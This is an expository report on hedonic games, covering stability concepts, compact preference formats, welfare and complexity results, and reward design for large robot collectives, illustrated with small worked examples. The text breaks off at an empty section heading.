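# Hedonic games: finding stable, high-value partitions of agents in near real time

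## What a hedonic game is and what makes a partition good

A hedonic game is a game-theoretic model of how individuals form groups when each cares only about who is in their own group. Economists devised it with people in mind, and Woeginger's survey *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) opens with the examples of households, sport clubs, political parties and trade unions. Computer scientists have since applied the model to programs and robots. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) lists uses that include research teams, coalition governments, clustering in social networks and sharing out tasks among wireless devices.

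A hedonic game has a finite number n of individuals, called *agents*. A *coalition* is any non-empty group of agents, even a single agent. The outcome of the game is a *partition*, often called a "coalition structure", which divides the agents into coalitions so that each agent belongs to exactly one.

Each agent has *preferences*, a ranking of all the coalitions it could belong to, with ties allowed. In a game with n agents, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these coalitions, because each of the other n − 1 agents is either in or out. With 20 agents, each agent has 524,288 coalitions to rank. Such rankings are too long to write out, so practical work uses a short rule that gives each agent a *utility*, a number that measures how much it values its coalition. The next section covers the common rules.

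In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to and is indifferent to how the other agents are grouped. With three agents, for example, agent 1 is indifferent between the partition where 2 and 3 pair up without it and the partition where all three are alone, since its own coalition is {1} in both. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) gives the example of athletes who split into running groups, where a runner's happiness depends only on how fast the others in the same group are. Hedonic games cannot express many real preferences, such as those of a party that wants its opponents to stay divided or a firm that fears a merger between two rivals. But because of this restriction, one can tell whether an agent would rather move by looking only at the coalition it is in and the one it might join.

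### Where the model came from

Coalitions have been central to game theory since von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), but for a long time theorists mostly asked how a coalition's members should divide what they earn together. According to *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010), theorists usually took the groups as given, or assumed that larger groups always do at least as well, so that everyone ends up in one *grand coalition*.

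In *Hedonic Coalitions*, Drèze and Greenberg (1980) model people whose utility depends on both the goods they consume and the coalition they belong to. They found, unexpectedly, that one coalition may have to transfer goods to another to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. They also introduced two concepts of "individual stability", which concern whether any one person has both the incentive and the opportunity to change coalitions.

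Later work left goods out of the model. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, studied games in which a player's payoff depends only on the members of her coalition, and looked for conditions under which no group would want to break away. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, also studied moves by one agent at a time. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024), in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, credit Bogomolnaia and Jackson with both Nash stability and the additive utilities used in the example that follows.

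### Four agents

Take agents a, b, c and d. Each of them puts a value on each of the others, and the values are symmetric, meaning that any two agents value each other equally:

- a and b: 3
- c and d: 3
- a and c: 2
- b and d: 2
- a and d: −4
- b and c: −4

An agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the other members of its coalition, so an agent on its own gets 0. Suppose four colleagues, a, b, c and d, mostly get along, except that a cannot stand d and b cannot stand c. The *welfare* of a partition is the sum of the agents' utilities. If a pairs with b and c with d, everyone gets 3 and welfare is 12. If a pairs with c and b with d, everyone gets 2 and welfare is 8.

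There are 15 partitions of four agents. Six are enough to separate all the concepts in this section except individual stability:

| Partition | Utilities of a, b, c, d | Welfare | Worst-off agent | Nash stable | Core stable | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b}, {c,d} | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| {a,c}, {b,d} | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 | yes | no | no |
| {a,b}, {c}, {d} | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | no | no | no |
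| {a,b,c,d} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| {a,b,c}, {d} | 5, −1, −2, 0 | 2 | −2 | no | no | yes |
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |

### Would anyone leave?

The weakest requirement is *individual rationality*: every agent does at least as well as it would alone. In this game that means nobody's utility is below 0. The partition {a,b,c}, {d} fails because b and c each gain from being with a but lose 4 from being with each other, which leaves b with 3 − 4 = −1 and c with 2 − 4 = −2. When every partition is allowed, an individually rational one always exists, since putting everyone alone qualifies. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the possible outcomes are constrained, deciding whether an individually rational one exists can become intractable.

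A partition is *Nash stable* if no agent prefers moving alone to another existing coalition or being on its own. For example, {a,c}, {b,d} is Nash stable. Agent a gets 2 now, but would get 3 − 4 = −1 if it joined b and d, and 0 if it were alone. The same sums hold for the other three agents. All four would be happier in {a,b}, {c,d}, but reaching that partition takes two agents moving at once, and Nash stability only rules out gains from moves by a single agent.

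The grand coalition is also Nash stable, because each agent gets 1 there and its only alternative is to leave and get 0. This game therefore has three Nash stable partitions, with welfare 12, 8 and 4. *GRAPE-S* (Diehl and Adams, 2023) uses hedonic games to assign robots to tasks, and it gives stable but poor partitions as the reason why algorithms for hedonic games cannot be applied directly to its problem. The designer chooses the robots' preferences, and the hard part is finding ones whose stable partitions are also good for the mission.

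Nash stability ignores the wishes of the agents who receive the newcomer. *Individual stability* takes them into account: a partition is individually stable if no agent can make an improving move without hurting a member of the coalition it joins. Start from {a,b,c}, {d}. Agent d would gain by joining the other three, since −4 + 2 + 3 = 1, but a would fall from 5 to 1. Under Nash stability d's wish to move counts against the partition. Under individual stability it does not, because a would object. (The partition is unstable either way, since b and c both want out.)

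In the four-agent game, Nash stability and individual stability happen to allow the same partitions. Bullinger and Kraiczy describe a two-agent game where they don't. Alice wants to be alone, and Bob wants to be with Alice. Bob joins Alice if they are apart, and Alice leaves if they are together, so neither partition is Nash stable. The partition that keeps them apart is individually stable, though, because Bob's move would hurt Alice. A later section covers which games are guaranteed to have a partition that meets each stability requirement.

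A partition is *core stable* if no group of agents would all be better off leaving to form their own coalition. The partition {a,c}, {b,d} is not core stable, because a and b can leave their partners and pair up, which raises each from 2 to 3. The grand coalition fails in the same way. The partition {a,b}, {c,d} is core stable. An agent can get more than 3 only in a coalition that includes both agents it likes and excludes the one it dislikes. But the two agents it likes always dislike each other, so they would end up below 0 and refuse to join.

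Every Nash stable partition is individually stable, and every individually stable partition is individually rational, since an agent can leave to be alone without anyone's consent. Core stable partitions are also individually rational, because a group that breaks away may consist of one agent. Neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other. The partition {a,c}, {b,d} is Nash stable but not core stable. The partition that keeps Alice and Bob apart is core stable, because Alice would never agree to form the pair, but it is not Nash stable.

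### How good is it for everyone?

Stability determines whether a partition will hold, but it is a poor guide to how good the partition is. Aziz and colleagues define several measures of a partition's value. The most common is *utilitarian welfare*, the sum of the agents' utilities, which this report calls "welfare" from here on. *Egalitarian welfare* is the utility of the worst-off agent. These two measures can rank partitions differently. In the table, {a,b}, {c}, {d} has a higher sum than the grand coalition (6 versus 4), but its worst-off agent has a lower utility (0 versus 1). Which partition is better depends on whether the aim is to maximize total utility or to guarantee every agent a minimum.

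Both measures assume that a value of 3 means as much to one agent as to another. Aziz and colleagues call this assumption debatable, and it is when the agents are people, but it is harmless when a designer assigns the values.

*Pareto optimality* does not require comparing one agent's utility with another's. A partition is Pareto optimal if no other partition makes some agent better off and none worse off. The partition {a,c}, {b,d} is not Pareto optimal, since {a,b}, {c,d} makes every agent better off. But {a,b,c}, {d} is Pareto optimal, even though two agents are worse off than they would be alone and welfare is only 2. This is because a gets 5 there and less in every other partition.

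A standard algorithm produces this example. Aziz and colleagues show that if no agent gives another a value of exactly 0, *serial dictatorship*, a method from resource allocation, quickly finds a Pareto optimal partition. It picks any agent, groups it with every remaining agent it likes, and repeats with whoever is left. Starting with a, it produces {a,b,c} and leaves d alone. Pareto optimality therefore takes little computation to achieve, but it is a poor target on its own.

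Welfare is a better target, but optimizing it takes much more computation. Aziz and colleagues prove that finding a partition with the highest sum of utilities is NP-hard, even when values are symmetric and never 0. No known algorithm solves such problems in time polynomial in the size of the input. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off agent is also NP-hard.

### Why not check every partition?

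Four agents can be partitioned in 15 ways, few enough to check by hand. The number of partitions, called the *Bell number*, grows very fast with the number of agents. The entry *Bell or exponential numbers* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 115,975 for 10 agents and 51,724,158,235,372 (about 5.2 × 10¹³) for 20. A computer that checks a billion partitions a second needs about 14 hours for 20 agents and about 147 years for 25.

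*Dynamic programming*, a smarter exact method, finds the best way to split every possible subset of the agents, starting with the small subsets, and builds the answer for the whole set from those. According to *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025), its running time grows as 3ⁿ. The base is 3 because, each time a subset is cut in two, every agent is in one part, in the other part, or outside the subset. At a billion steps a second, 24 agents take just under five minutes, 25 agents take 14 minutes, and 40 agents take 385 years.

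Diehl and Adams work on *collectives*, groups of more than 50 robots and potentially thousands, for military and disaster-response missions. In one of their examples, robots must keep watch over an urban area, secure buildings and search for hazards outdoors at the same time. Tasks and surroundings change quickly on such missions, so a partition that takes hours to compute would be out of date before the robots could use it. They take "real time" to mean seconds and "near real time" to mean under five minutes, which is the limit that matters for these missions. The communication network is also often temporary and has little bandwidth, so methods that need a central computer in constant contact with every robot are less suitable.

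Their quality threshold is 95% of the possible utility. *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation* (Pusalkar and Adams, 2026) keeps both thresholds for collectives of up to 10,000 robots. Utility here is measured for the mission as a whole. The user gives each task a value, which the collective earns only if the coalition on that task can complete it. *Percent utility* is the value earned as a share of the value of all tasks. If three tasks are worth 50, 30 and 20 and the robots can complete only the first two, percent utility is 80.

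Percent utility therefore differs from welfare, which adds up what the agents themselves get. It can also understate how well an algorithm did, because even the best possible partition scores below 100% when there are too few robots for all the tasks. Pusalkar and Adams avoid this problem in their tests by generating only missions that the collective has the skills to complete in full. The two thresholds, five minutes and 95%, are conventions that Adams's group at Oregon State University chose for the missions it has in mind, and they don't follow from any theorem. Under these thresholds, the task is to find, within five minutes, a partition of a thousand or more robots that achieves at least 95% of the available value.

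## Writing down agents' preferences compactly

Full rankings of coalitions are too long to write out, so a program that has to divide a thousand robots into groups needs a shorter description of their preferences. *Boolean Hedonic Games* (2015) points out that most compact formats cannot express every preference. Choosing a format is therefore a modelling decision, and it strongly influences how large the groups will be before any algorithm runs.

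Some formats can still describe any game, but they may grow as long as the full list. *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games* (2015) mentions two. In an *individually rational list*, each agent ranks only the coalitions it likes at least as much as being alone. The other coalitions can be left out when the goal is a stable partition, because an agent in any of them would leave to be alone. The list is short for a picky agent. Among 1,000 agents, one that accepts only pairs has 999 pairs to rank. A *hedonic coalition net* is a set of weighted rules, such as "add 5 if b is present and c is not".

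Most work goes further and fixes a formula for each agent's utility. The table lists the main formulas for the utility of agent i, where n is the number of agents.

| Kind of game | Utility of agent i in its coalition | Input | Entries for 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | any ranking | a rank for every coalition, from every agent | 10,485,760 |
| Additively separable | sum of the values i gives the other members | a value for each ordered pair of agents | 380 |
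| Fractional | that sum ÷ coalition size | the same | 380 |
| Modified fractional | that sum ÷ (coalition size − 1), or 0 if alone | the same | 380 |
| Friend-seeking | friends − enemies/n | "friend" or "enemy" for each ordered pair | 380 |
| Enemy-averse | friends − n × enemies | the same | 380 |
| Anonymous | depends only on coalition size | a value for each size, from every agent | 400 |
| Common utility | one number shared by all members | a value for each coalition | 1,048,575 |
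| Two types (ten agents of each) | depends on the share of i's own type | a type and 64 values for each agent | 1,300 |
| Positions on a line | minus the average distance to the others | a position for each agent | 20 |

### Adding up values

In an additively separable game, the kind behind the four-agent example, agent i gives each other agent j a value vᵢ(j), and its utility in coalition C is

uᵢ(C) = Σ vᵢ(j), summed over the members j of C other than i.

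For 1,000 agents the input is 999,000 values, or half that if the values are symmetric. A computer handles this easily, but it would be impractical to ask a thousand people 999 questions each. Fioravantes and colleagues store the values as a network with links only where a value differs from 0, so an agent that cares about ten others needs ten entries.

The sum works when a member contributes the same amount whoever else is there, but it cannot express that one programmer is enough. In *Roles and Teams Hedonic Game*, Spradling, Goldsmith and colleagues describe a student project in which Huxley wants to join Clover when Clover needs a programmer but not when she needs a writer. In their model, agents value roles instead of people, and each agent assigns a number to every pairing of a team composition with its own role in it. They had the online game League of Legends in mind, which has about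 ten basic roles and teams of up to five. Ten roles and five places allow 2,002 compositions, so a player has to give at most 10,010 numbers, whereas an additive game would need one for each of millions of other players.

### Sum or average

Suppose an agent is paired with a partner it values at 4, and a third agent it values at 3 could join them.

| Formula | With the partner only | With both | Newcomer raises utility if its value is above |
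|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 |
| Fractional | 4/2 = 2 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 | 2 |
| Modified fractional | 4/1 = 4 | 7/2 = 3.5 | 4 |

The last column follows from a little algebra. If the current sum is S and the coalition has m members, the fractional utility rises when (S + x)/(m + 1) > S/m, which simplifies to x > S/m, so the newcomer's value x must exceed the agent's current utility. The same holds for the modified version, with m − 1 in place of m. The thresholds differ because the fractional formula counts the agent itself as a member worth 0, which lowers its average. A newcomer reduces the weight of that zero, so the agent can gain even from someone it likes less than its present partner. Bullinger (2020), in *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, gives this side effect as the reason for the modified formula, which averages over the other members only.

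The three formulas lead to groups of different sizes. Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2017), in *Fractional Hedonic Games*, use six agents in two triangles of friends, where each agent also has one friend in the other triangle. A friend is worth 1 and anyone else 0. Each agent's utility is then:

| Formula | All six together | Two triangles | Three pairs of friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 1 |
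| Fractional | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Modified fractional | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Under the sum, everyone wants to be in one group. This always happens when no value is negative, so the sum is useless for finding communities in a network of friendships. The fractional formula picks out the triangles. It gives each member of a group of k mutual friends (k − 1)/k, so a larger group is better as long as its members are all friends. Fractional games therefore suit clustering and also political parties, whose members gain influence as the party grows but lose by disagreeing. Aziz, Brandl and colleagues describe work by Weese and colleagues that applied the model to changes of political boundaries in Japan. The algorithm typically needed a few hours for about 1,000 players, which is fine for redrawing boundaries but far too slow for robots on a mission.

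Under the modified formula, agents are indifferent between triangles and pairs. Bullinger proves that there is always a highest-welfare partition made up only of groups of two and three, and perhaps single agents. For example, a group of four can always be split into pairs without losing welfare. Four agents can form two pairs in three ways, and these three pairings together use each of the six relationships once. In the group of four, each agent gets a third of the sum of its values for the other three, so the group's welfare is the average of the three pairings' welfare, and at least one pairing must be as good as the group. Modified fractional games therefore suit problems where groups of two or three make sense, such as matching people to work together, but they suit clustering badly.

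With an average, an agent's utility can fall when someone it likes joins its group. If the newcomer in the first example had a value of 1, the fractional utility would fall from 2 to 1.67. Aziz, Brandl and colleagues compare this to a dispute in population ethics over whether to judge a population by its total or its average well-being, and neither formula is clearly right.

Averages also allow stable partitions with very little value. *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2018) describes agents in a chain, each valuing its neighbours at 1 and everyone else at 0. With 1,000 agents in a single group, most get 2/999, and total welfare is 2. This partition is still Nash stable because an agent can only leave to be alone, which gives it 0. Splitting the chain into neighbouring pairs gives each agent 1, for a total welfare of 1,000.

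### Friends and enemies

People can say whom they like more easily than how much. In friends-and-enemies games, each agent labels every other agent a friend or an enemy. *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio, 2025) describes the two usual ways to turn these labels into preferences over coalitions. Friend-seeking agents prefer coalitions with more friends and, when the number of friends is equal, those with fewer enemies. Enemy-averse agents put having fewer enemies first and use the number of friends to break ties.

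Friend-seeking and enemy-averse preferences are both additively separable, and both give a friend a value of 1. With n agents, a friend-seeking agent values an enemy at −1/n, so all the enemies it could meet count for less than one friend. An enemy-averse agent values an enemy at −n, so one enemy counts for more than any number of friends. *A Simulator for Hedonic Games* (2017) compares a coalition of 8 friends and 600 enemies with one of 7 friends and no enemies. With 1,000 agents, the friend-seeking utilities are 8 − 0.6 = 7.4 and 7, so the agent chooses the first coalition. The enemy-averse utilities are −599,992 and 7, so the agent chooses the second.

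The two rules give opposite results for the chain of 1,000 agents, where neighbours are friends and everyone else is an enemy. If the agents are friend-seeking, the group of all 1,000 is core stable because any smaller group would separate somebody from a friend, even though most members are grouped with two friends and 997 enemies. If they are enemy-averse, nobody will stay in a group that contains an enemy, so the largest acceptable groups are pairs. Neither result seems sensible for a seating plan. Letting agents also be neutral about each other is closer to how people feel about most strangers. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games: Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* (Schierreich and Schlotter, 2026) uses such a model to assign children to summer camp cabins.

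### Numbers, mixtures and shared payoffs

In an anonymous game, an agent cares only about the size of its coalition, not who else is in it. *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* (2022) defines these preferences as a ranking of the sizes from 1 to n. This model suits crowded resources and fleets of identical robots. In task allocation, a robot ranks pairs of a task and a headcount, such as "task 3 with five robots". With 20 tasks and 1,000 robots, each robot has 20,000 pairs to rank, so designers use a formula instead of a list.

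Anonymity fails once agents differ in a way that matters to the others. A modest extension gives each agent one of a few types. *Hedonic Diversity Games* (Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi, 2019) studies the case of two types, where an agent cares only about the share of its own type in its coalition. Some agents may want similar company and others a mixture. With ten agents of each type, each agent ranks 64 possible shares instead of 524,288 coalitions. The number of mixtures rises quickly with the number of types, so this approach helps less as agents become more varied.

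If all agents of a type have the same preferences, it is enough to write down one set of preferences per type. Aziz, Brandl and colleagues give the example of bakers and millers choosing a neighbourhood. Each wants many of the other trade, as customers or suppliers, and few of its own, as competitors. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's utility as the number of agents of other types divided by the number of its own type. In the paper's example, one place has 5 bakers and 7 millers and another has 3 of each. A baker at the second place gets 3/3 = 1 and would get 7/6 by moving to the first. A miller at the first gets 5/7 and would get 3/4 by moving to the second.

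In games with *common utility*, all members of a coalition get the same amount. *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (Caskurlu and Kizilkaya, 2022) gives the examples of business partners who split profits equally and students who get one grade for a joint project. Storing one number per coalition instead of one per member cuts the table for 20 agents from 10.5 million entries to about 1 million. The table still grows exponentially with the number of agents, so in practice the values have to come from a formula or from an individually rational list.

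Equal payoffs remove conflict inside a coalition, but stable partitions can still have low welfare. Suppose agent 1 gets 1.01 on its own, a group of all n agents gives every member 1, and every other coalition gives 0. Agent 1 will leave to be alone, and the rest then get nothing. Total welfare is 1.01 in every stable partition, but it would be n if everyone stayed together. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that even the best core stable partition can fall short of the optimal welfare by a factor of up to n.

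### Positions, and limits on groups

The recent paper *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* describes each agent with a single number, a position such as a runner's pace or a voter's place between left and right. Agents want to be near the others in their group, and which group an agent prefers depends on how the model combines the distances. In one example, an agent at position 7 compares two groups. Members of the first are 1.4 away on average, but the furthest is 3 away. In the second, the average and the maximum are both 2. An agent that minimizes the average distance joins the first, and one that minimizes the maximum joins the second. A third version uses the share of members beyond a cutoff distance, and the agent's choice flips when the cutoff changes from 1 to 2.

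If an agent alone counts as having distance 0, leaving everyone alone is trivially optimal in this model. With the sum, putting everyone in one group is trivially optimal when no value is negative. The usual remedy is to limit the number or size of groups, and real problems tend to have such limits anyway, since there are only so many coaches, tables or cabins. Schierreich and Schlotter distinguish four kinds of limit, all with a fixed number k of groups: any sizes, sizes that differ by at most one, exact sizes, and a minimum and maximum size for each group. These limits add at most 2k numbers to the input.

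If the only limit is a maximum group size, every agent can still be alone, but with a minimum size or a fixed number of groups there may be no individually rational partition. For enemy-averse agents, deciding whether one exists with a fixed number of groups is a graph colouring problem, where each group is a colour and no two enemies may share one. This is already hard with three groups.

Size limits also change which moves are worth considering. If every coalition's size is fixed, no agent can leave without breaking the rules, so *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* considers swaps in which two agents exchange places and both gain. For sizes that are bounded, *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (2025) also considers versions of stability that count only moves within the bounds. Under these versions, an agent that wants to join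 a full coalition does not make the partition unstable.

### When the planner designs the utilities

A planner who asks people for their preferences has to accept the answers, even if, as with Alice and Bob, no partition is Nash stable. With robots, the planner chooses the preferences, and good preferences are ones whose stable partitions also serve the mission.

Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) formalize the design of agents' rewards in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*. Each task yields a value W(j) to the mission when j agents work on it, and the designer chooses a reward f(j) that each of those agents receives. An agent then needs to know only the rewards for the tasks it could choose and how many agents are working on each.

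The choice of f matters even with two robots and two tasks, A worth 100 and B worth 40, where one robot can complete either task.

| Reward for each robot on a task | Each robot if both are on A | A robot that moves to B | Stable outcome | Value completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's full value | 100 | 40 | both on A | 100 of 140 |
| An equal share of the value | 50 | 40 | both on A | 100 of 140 |
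| What the robot adds to the mission | 0 | 40 | one on each | 140 of 140 |

Under the first two rules, too many robots join A and B is left undone. The third rule, the *marginal contribution*, avoids this because a second robot on A adds nothing. Paccagnan and colleagues apply it to vehicles that each hit a target of value v with probability p. The j-th vehicle on the target adds v·p·(1 − p)ʲ⁻¹. With v = 100 and p = 0.5, the first adds 50, the second 25 and the third 12.5.

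When agents' preferences are based on marginal contributions, a stable assignment in this problem achieves at least half of the best possible value, but it may achieve barely more than half. Suppose robot 1 can reach A (worth 101) or B (worth 100), and robot 2 can reach A or C (worth 1). If robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes C, neither gains by moving, and the mission earns 102. It would earn 201 if robot 1 took B and robot 2 took A.

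Paccagnan and colleagues show that rewards that differ from the mission's total value can carry much better guarantees for stable outcomes than giving every robot that total as its utility. They find the best rewards with a linear program small enough to solve efficiently. For tasks where each extra robot adds no more than the one before, *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) guarantees that every stable outcome has at least a fraction 1 − c/e of the best possible value, where e ≈ 2.718 and c, between 0 and 1, measures how sharply the returns diminish. In the worst case, c = 1, this fraction is about 63%.

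These guarantees do not cover tasks that need a minimum number of robots and yield nothing until the last required robot joins. Suppose a task worth 90 needs three robots, and each robot that joins incurs a small travel cost. If all the robots are idle, none will set out alone, since it would incur the cost and earn nothing. The partition in which every robot is idle is therefore Nash stable.

Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017), in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, deal with this by giving robots an incentive to join a task before it has enough robots to be worth anything. A robot's basic utility is an equal share of the task's reward minus its travel cost, and in some tests the reward peaks at a desired team size. For a task that needs at least R robots, they replace the utility of the first R places with an artificial one, high enough that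 a robot prefers any of those places to joining a task that already has its minimum. In their example, 100 robots all much prefer two tasks to a third that needs five robots, but with the artificial utility the third task gets its five. The method works as long as there are enough robots to meet every minimum, and the planner must use the original utilities to calculate the partition's value.

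## Choosing a stability requirement that can be met

Some games have no Nash stable partition, even with only two agents. In the example from the first section, Bob wants to be with Alice and Alice wants to be alone, so one of them always has a reason to move.

Individual stability stops the chase by letting Alice refuse Bob. In general, it gives a veto to the coalition that an agent wants to join. *Contractual Nash stability* instead gives the veto to the coalition that the agent would leave, as if membership were a contract. A partition meets this requirement if every improving move would hurt a member of the coalition the agent leaves. *Contractual individual stability* gives both coalitions a veto.

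| Requirement | Who can veto a move | Alice and Bob apart | Alice and Bob together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash stable | nobody | unstable | unstable |
| Individually stable | the coalition joined | stable | unstable |
| Contractually Nash stable | the coalition left | unstable | stable |
| Contractually individually stable | both | stable | stable |

Each added veto makes a stability requirement easier to meet but weaker. With both vetoes, a stable partition always exists. Every move they allow helps the mover and hurts nobody, so it raises welfare, and because there are finitely many partitions, these moves must eventually stop.

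Such a partition is also quick to find, although the published algorithm had to be corrected. In that algorithm, published in 2013 by Aziz and colleagues, agents take turns either starting a coalition with all their remaining friends or joining an existing one. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* gives a game where this fails. An agent chooses a coalition based on its current members, but would have done better in another one because friends could have followed it there. The corrected algorithm counts those friends before the agent chooses.

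The four-agent game from the first section shows the weakness of the double veto. In the partition {a,b,c}, {d}, both b and c would rather be alone, but a likes them both and would be worse off without them, so a vetoes their departure. The partition is contractually individually stable even though b and c are kept in their coalition against their will. A designer of robots may not mind this, but people generally would.

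### When one veto is not enough

Individual stability does not have this defect, since nobody can veto an agent's decision to be alone. But some games have no individually stable partition. Peters and Elkind's *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games* uses such a game, in which five agents sit in a ring. Each agent likes its two neighbours, preferring the next one clockwise to the previous one, and regards the other two agents as enemies. Let the next agent be worth 2, the previous one 1 and an enemy −4.

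Any three of the five agents include two who are not neighbours, so a coalition of three or more always contains an agent with an enemy. That agent gets at most 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 and leaves. A stable partition can therefore contain only single agents and pairs of neighbours. Since five is odd, at least one agent is alone. The agent just before it in the ring is either alone too or paired with its second choice, so it has at most 1 and can get 2 by joining the lone agent. The lone agent would accept, because its value rises from 0 to 1. Therefore no partition is individually stable, and none is core stable either, because the same two agents would break away together.

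If the agents keep making such moves, the gap travels round the ring. Starting from {1,2}, {3,4}, {5}, agent 4 joins 5, then 2 joins 3, 5 joins 1, 3 joins 4, and 1 joins 2. These five moves restore the starting partition. Contractual Nash stability gives the abandoned partner a veto, which would have stopped the first move, but according to Bullinger and Kraiczy, some games have no partition that satisfies it.

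### Symmetric values guarantee a Nash stable partition

In both examples the agents disagree about how much they are worth to each other. When the two agents in every pair value each other equally, an additively separable game always has a Nash stable partition, even without vetoes. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved this, and the proof is short. Suppose agent i leaves coalition C for coalition D and gains by it.

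1. Let S(C) be the sum of i's values for the other members of C, and S(D) the sum of its values for the members of D. Agent i gains g = S(D) − S(C), which is above 0.
2. Each agent left behind in C loses the value it gave to i. By symmetry this is the value i gave to it, so together these agents lose S(C).
3. Each agent in D gains its value for i, so together they gain S(D).
4. Nobody else's coalition changes. The other agents therefore gain S(D) − S(C) = g between them, and welfare rises by 2g.

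Welfare counts every pair of agents twice, once from each side. Counting each pair once gives the *internal value* of the partition, which is half the welfare. Each improving move raises the internal value by exactly the mover's gain. A single number for the whole partition that rises with every improving move is called a *potential function*. Because it always rises, the agents can never return to an earlier partition, and there are finitely many partitions, so the moves must end. They can end only when no agent wants to move, which means the partition is Nash stable.

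By the same argument, the partition with the highest welfare is Nash stable, since any improving move would raise welfare further. Other partitions can also be stable. Suppose everyone in the four-agent game starts alone. If a joins c and then b joins d, the internal value rises from 0 to 2 to 4, and the moves end at a welfare of 8. If a joins b and then c joins d, it rises from 0 to 3 to 6, and the moves end at the highest possible welfare, 12.

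Even with symmetric values, the partition with the highest welfare may not be core stable. Suppose b and c value each other at 4, a and b at 3, c and d at 3, and every other pair at −10. The partition {a,b}, {c,d} has the highest welfare, 12, and is Nash stable. But b and c can each go from 3 to 4 by forming their own group, so the partition is not core stable, even though their old partners would lose 6 in total.

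The proof also does not carry over to fractional games, where an agent's utility is its average value for the members of its coalition, because a newcomer changes the weight of each existing member. Bullinger and Kraiczy report that symmetric fractional games may have no individually stable partition, although a Nash stable one exists if all values are 0 or 1.

Size limits can remove the guarantee that a stable partition exists. Suppose there are four agents and groups must have two or three members. One popular agent and each of the other three value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. The agents can only form two pairs, and either agent in the pair without the popular one would rather join the other pair, leaving its partner alone in a group that is too small. *Single-Deviation Stability* shows that if such moves count against a partition, even the weakest of the four requirements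 can be impossible to meet. If they don't, the potential argument works as before, and any symmetric game that can be divided within the limits has a Nash stable partition. An organiser can therefore restore the guarantee by forbidding people to leave a group that would become too small.

### Why the guaranteed partition can be hard to reach

The proof gives two ways to find a Nash stable partition. One is to maximise welfare, which is NP-hard. The other is to let agents move until none of them wants to, and its usefulness here depends on how long that takes.

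Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, answer it with a class of problems called *PLS* ("polynomial local search"). In a PLS problem, every candidate solution has a score and a set of neighbouring solutions. It must be quick to produce a first solution, compute a solution's score, and find a better neighbour or establish that there is none. The task is to reach a solution that has no better neighbour. Here the solutions are partitions, the score is the internal value, and two partitions are neighbours if a single-agent move turns one into the other.

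A problem is *PLS-complete* if it is in PLS and every other problem in PLS can be translated into it. Finding a Nash stable partition in a symmetric additively separable game is PLS-complete. Gairing and Savani prove this by translating from *party affiliation*, a problem already known to be PLS-complete, in which each player chooses one of two parties and wants to be with the players it values. A hedonic game allows any number of coalitions, so the translation adds two special agents to force exactly two. Every player values both special agents at the same large number W, and the two value each other at −M, where M is larger than the sum of all the W's. The special agents therefore separate in every stable partition, and every player joins one or the other. Since W is the same on both sides, it doesn't affect which side a player prefers, so the stable partitions of the new game match the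 stable outcomes of the old one.

A fast algorithm for a PLS-complete problem would settle several long-open questions, so researchers believe there is none. The problem is probably not NP-hard, though, since that would imply NP = coNP, which few expect. Finding one improving move is quick, so if every game reached stability after a polynomial number of moves, making those moves would be a fast algorithm. Therefore, unless all PLS problems are easy, any quick rule for choosing the next move will, in some games, need a number of moves that grows faster than any polynomial.

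Such games need enormous values. Gairing and Savani's constructions use values that double or triple from one level to the next, which allows exponentially many steps. A designer can avoid this worst case by keeping values to small whole numbers, because each move then raises the internal value by at least 1. With 1,000 agents and values between −10 and 10, there are 499,500 pairs, so the internal value cannot exceed 4,995,000. If everyone starts alone, the internal value starts at 0, so the moves end after at most 4,995,000 steps.

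Gairing and Savani also ask which vetoes make the search easier. A veto on entry does not, since finding an individually stable partition is also PLS-complete, although it becomes easy if at most two coalitions may form. A veto on leaving does make it easier if every agent starts alone. An agent on its own moves only to a coalition that gives it more than 0, so it values at least one member there above 0, and by symmetry that member values it equally. From then on, each of the two can veto the other's departure. Every move therefore locks at least one more agent in place, so 1,000 agents reach a contractually Nash stable partition after at most 999 moves. As described above, later arrivals may still make a coalition unpleasant for members who can no longer leave.

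Voting rules lie between these cases. If an agent needs majority approval from both the coalition it leaves and the one it joins, the moves end quickly. If it needs approval only from the one it joins, finding a stable partition is PLS-complete again.

### Deciding whether a stable partition exists

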